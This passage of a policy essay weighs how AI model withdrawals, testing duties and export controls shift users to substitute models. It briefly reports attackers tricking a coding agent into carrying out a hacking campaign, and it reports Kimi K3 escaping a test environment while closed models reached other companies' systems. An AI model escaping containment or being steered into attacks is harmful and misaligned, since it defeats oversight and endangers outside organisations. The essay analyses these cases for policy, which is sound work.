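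The accord leaves out more companies but commits its signatories to less. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement and doesn't appear to apply to the wider industry. Meta signed it but also publishes open-weight models, whose use it can monitor only when it runs them itself.

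Chinese developers face regulation too. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that every AI service offered to the Chinese public must first pass a security assessment, and that developers had filed more than 700 large models by the end of 2025. But an American company that downloads and alters a Chinese model can learn little about its own version from that assessment.

### Sudden withdrawal and testing before release

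Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours of the June order. A testing requirement leaves the model on sale, and customers notice only a later release, a higher price or more refusals.

Graylin and Rosenwasser build their case on this difference. They argue that a sudden loss of access teaches foreign buyers that depending on American AI is risky, and they list three models released within days of the order: Z.ai's GLM-5.2, one from Rio de Janeiro's city government, and one that a Japanese laboratory advertised as free from export controls. They describe all three releases as responses to the order. The marketing may have been a response, but Z.ai can't have trained GLM-5.2 in a few days. They also cite the growth of Chinese models on OpenRouter, but most of that growth came before June.

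Satellite navigation is a better precedent for Woodward and Rogoyski's argument. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe then built Galileo, Russia revived its own system and China built another, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Building alternatives on this scale takes years, so a study of a 19-day shutdown would miss this response. However, people still use GPS. Most phones now use several of these systems together, so a country can pay for an alternative without giving up the original.

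There is less reason to expect testing duties to drive users away. UK AISI found that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months in hacking ability, and a 30-day review would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. California's law had been in force for about seven months when Ramp recorded a rise in the share of businesses paying Anthropic. This is weak evidence, because the law's duties are light and demand for AI was growing anyway.

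Many companies have already moved the work that is easiest to shift to cheaper models. Huang and Li reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in July that the delivery company DoorDash sent its hardest tasks to Fable and simpler ones to a Chinese model, according to its co-founder, and that the legal-services firm Harvey divided its work similarly. They did this to save money rather than to avoid a rule. The tasks still on frontier models are the ones cheaper models are least able to take over, which should keep *s*, the share of abandoned use that moves to the substitute, fairly low.

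Refusals could change this if developers pass the test by blocking more requests, including harmless ones.

### Where users go and what happens there

Gomes gives the broadest evidence that restrictions push people into less supervised channels. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. American prosecutors also broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips. Both cases show people evading rules, but neither shows whether they moved to less-tested models. An employee who breaks an office ban may well be using ChatGPT, which is among the most tested products.

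The claim that substitutes are less studied holds for modified copies of open-weight models and for foreign hosted services. It is much weaker for GLM-5.3 and wrong for Opus 4.8, because outsiders have tested both.

A Chinese espionage campaign in 2025 gives the best reason to think that open-weight substitutes are worse in use. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how a state-sponsored group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into doing 80% to 90% of the tactical work of an attack on about 30 organisations. Anthropic could detect the campaign because it ran the model. Nobody could have detected it that way if the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers.

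Evidence on accidents doesn't favour closed models in the same way. According to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute but attacked no outside site. Closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached other companies' systems. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute the OpenAI incident to reduced safeguards and poor isolation, which a rule about public release wouldn't have addressed.

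### How large *s* and *r* must be

The condition *s × r > 1*, where *r* is the substitute's harm relative to the original, applies when a rule removes a product and everyone has to give it up. A testing duty needs two more terms. Let *d* be the share of use that leaves the frontier model because of the duty, and let *f* be the fraction by which testing reduces the harm from the use that stays. If total harm was 1 before the duty, it is now

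*(1 − d) × (1 − f) + d × s × r*

This is greater than 1 only if

*s × r > 1 + f × (1 − d) ÷ d*

The original condition applies again under a full withdrawal, because *d* is then 1, and under a duty that prevents no harm, because *f* is then 0.

In routine use, the harms are errors, leaked data and hijacked agents. Suppose, for illustration, that a duty drives away 5% of use and cuts the harm from the rest by 10%. Total harm then rises only if *s × r* exceeds 2.9.

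| Share of abandoned use that moves to open-weight models (*s*) | *r* needed after a full withdrawal | *r* needed after the testing duty |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6.7 | 19 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 3.2 |

The little evidence on ordinary users suggests that *r* is around 1, so the duty would very probably reduce harm. Even if it prevented nothing and all 5% moved to a model 20% more harmful, total harm would rise by only 1%. Withdrawing every advanced closed model at once would be riskier, because *s* could approach 90%, and a slightly worse substitute would then be enough to raise total harm.

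**Rare catastrophic misuse.** Determined attackers will look hard for a replacement, so *s* may be close to 1. For GLM-5.3, *r* might be 1.7 or 8.6, depending on how many of an attacker's requests the closed model's safeguards block. Suppose a duty drives away 20% of attackers and makes the remaining 80% succeed 30% less often. With *s* at 1, the threshold for *r* is then 2.2, and expected harm falls by 10% if *r* is 1.7 but more than doubles if *r* is 8.6.

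A backfire looks possible on these numbers, but they rest on the assumption that attackers need a rule to make them switch. GLM-5.3 has been free to download since August 2026. An attacker who would do more damage with it can already use it, and one who knows both models and still chooses the closed one presumably gets more out of the closed one, so losing access would make him less dangerous. A rule would increase this kind of harm mainly through attackers who hadn't realised how capable the open-weight models were. There may be some attackers like this, particularly if a well-publicised ban prompts them to look for alternatives, but the 20% in the example is probably far too high.

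The effect on defenders is a more serious concern. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a country cut off from frontier models could face attackers who still have nearly equivalent tools. Harm could then rise even if no attackers switched products, and the formula omits this because it includes only the harm that users do. They also say that much defensive work, such as sorting through logs or deciding which software to patch first, doesn't need a frontier model. The loss would fall mostly on organisations hunting for unknown flaws, as Mythos 5's selected partners were doing.

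### One capability test for open and closed models

MacCarthy proposes applying the same pre-release review to every capable model and banning those that fail. This would remove the advantage that open-weight developers now have in federal policy, much as regulating chemicals as a class removes the advantage that close relatives of a restricted chemical would otherwise have.

Critics reply that testing an open-weight model is pointless because users can strip out its safeguards in minutes. The best answer is to test what the model can do with its safeguards removed. The results would still apply after someone strips a downloaded copy, except for any abilities that further training adds. MacCarthy answers instead that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or by training another model on their outputs. This argument is weaker because the developer of a closed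 model can watch who is fine-tuning it and stop them.

A regulator can apply the same test to every model and still treat them differently. If two models are equally good at writing attacks, it could reasonably allow the closed one, because its developer can filter requests and withdraw it, but refuse release of the other's weights. Open-weight developers would object that this amounts to a ban. It would for models with the most dangerous abilities, but most models would pass the test.

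The test looks practical for hacking ability, since CAISI and UK AISI published results on Kimi K3 a week after its release, within a 30-day window. But a federal test would not affect weights already in circulation, and foreign developers could ignore it unless passing were required for access to the American market, as MacCarthy suggests.

Officials also have to decide which models to test. A threshold based on the number of operations used in training is easy to apply but misses small models trained on the outputs of larger ones, while a threshold based on ability can be applied only after some testing. Briefly screening every widely used model, then fully testing those that do well, would avoid most of this problem.

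### Duties on hosts and deployers

MacCarthy points out that most people get published weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. A ban on published weights might therefore be more enforceable than it seems, even though copies spread worldwide within minutes.

Duties on hosts work much better for large models than small ones. Even at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, more than 40 times the memory of a top consumer graphics card, so most users need a host. Gomes notes that smaller models run on ordinary computers with free software, where no cloud company can see how they are used. A well-funded criminal group could also rent servers abroad. The duties would stop casual misuse of the largest models but would prevent much less of the other misuse.

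Duties on deployers, the businesses that put a model to work, apply whichever model they pick. A company that must limit what its AI agents can reach, keep records and report accidents can't avoid those duties by switching to an untested model. Woodward and Rogoyski's view that much of the risk is a problem of containment supports this option, and any organisation can practise containment without owning a frontier model. According to Gomes, the EU's revised product liability law also makes companies that deploy modified models liable for harm. But criminals won't comply, so deployer duties suit routine harms and need a capability test alongside them.

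### Phased starts and forecasts of substitution

A phased start gives users time to test alternatives before a rule takes effect, but it should come with an assessment of the likely replacements. European paper makers had more than three years' notice of the restriction on BPA in receipts, yet they waited until the last year and then mostly switched to BPS, which was no better studied.

For AI rules, the order of the phases matters more than their length. If closed developers had to comply two years before open-weight developers, the rule would give open-weight developers the advantage that critics fear. The accord's staged dates apply only to its signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum controls in place by 31 January 2027.

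Governments can't always phase in a response to a newly discovered flaw, because months of notice would give attackers time to exploit it, but they can still choose a narrower response. Anthropic got the June controls lifted after adding a classifier that blocks the reported method. The government might have achieved the same result without a worldwide shutdown by ordering the company to add the classifier within days and switch off the affected function until then.

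Before restricting a model, officials could also publish a forecast of where its users will go. They would estimate *s* separately for ordinary users and likely attackers, name the nearest substitutes, report how much testing each has had and give a range for *r*. Routing and payment companies already hold much of the data they would need. A forecast in June would have identified Opus 4.8 as the easiest replacement for Fable 5. The Commerce Department published no criteria for the order, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

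Such forecasts could become another way to delay rules, and companies facing a rule benefit from high estimates of switching. Manufacturers commissioned the study that gave the highest estimate of the neonicotinoid ban's cost to farmers. Setting a short deadline, using an independent forecaster and later comparing the forecast with what users did would reduce both problems. In an emergency, officials could act first and publish the forecast within a month.

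### Limits on foreign models

Governments could instead try to reduce *s* by restricting the substitutes. MacCarthy reports that in 2026 some American officials suggested restricting Chinese open-weight models in retaliation for their developers allegedly training on American models' outputs. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued in a joint statement in July that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. All of these companies had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models, and OpenAI and Anthropic compete with those models for customers.

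A ban on Chinese models would probably not increase routine harm, because most businesses would move to American models that have been tested at least as much. Those businesses would lose the low prices that attracted them. The ban would do little to prevent catastrophic misuse, since attackers would keep their copies of the Chinese models.

The Little Tech Association, like Woodward and Rogoyski, draws a more useful distinction between services that foreign companies operate and public weights that run on American servers. A foreign-run service can expose data and change without notice, while users control their own copy of the weights. Stricter rules for foreign-run services that handle sensitive data would target the substitute that outsiders know least about, whereas banning the weights would remove the version they can test.

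The Commerce Department has also acted on supply, with a November rule that limits Chinese companies' access to advanced chips through data centres anywhere in the world (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The rule may widen the gap between Chinese and American models, but it doesn't restrict Americans' use of Chinese models.

### Beijing's own limits

Chinese policy may affect the supply of substitutes more than American policy does. In July 2026, Chinese officials and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai were discussing possible limits on foreign access to China's best models, according to Huang and Li's Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The options reportedly included delaying public releases.

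On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Exporters would need a licence for the weights of models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, have at least two trillion parameters, or rank in the world's top ten for certain abilities, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* names Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as models meeting the size threshold. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and open-source exports may qualify for automatic licences.

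The consultation on the controls closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as proposed on 3 December. Exporters of the listed technologies have had to register their exports since 16 October. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October, so Beijing has not blocked either.

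The draft would leave foreigners free to use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. If Beijing granted few licences for weights, users abroad would have to move from copies they can test and run themselves to services on Chinese companies' servers. These services are the least evaluated of the main substitutes, so a Chinese security rule could cause the kind of switch that critics expect from American regulation.

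Some Chinese developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the offensive hacking abilities of new models. The draft may not be the only cause, because Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights for a security review in August, two months before the draft appeared. If the trend continues, *r* will fall for attackers who rely on new Chinese releases, but not for those using older ones. In October, for example, the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.
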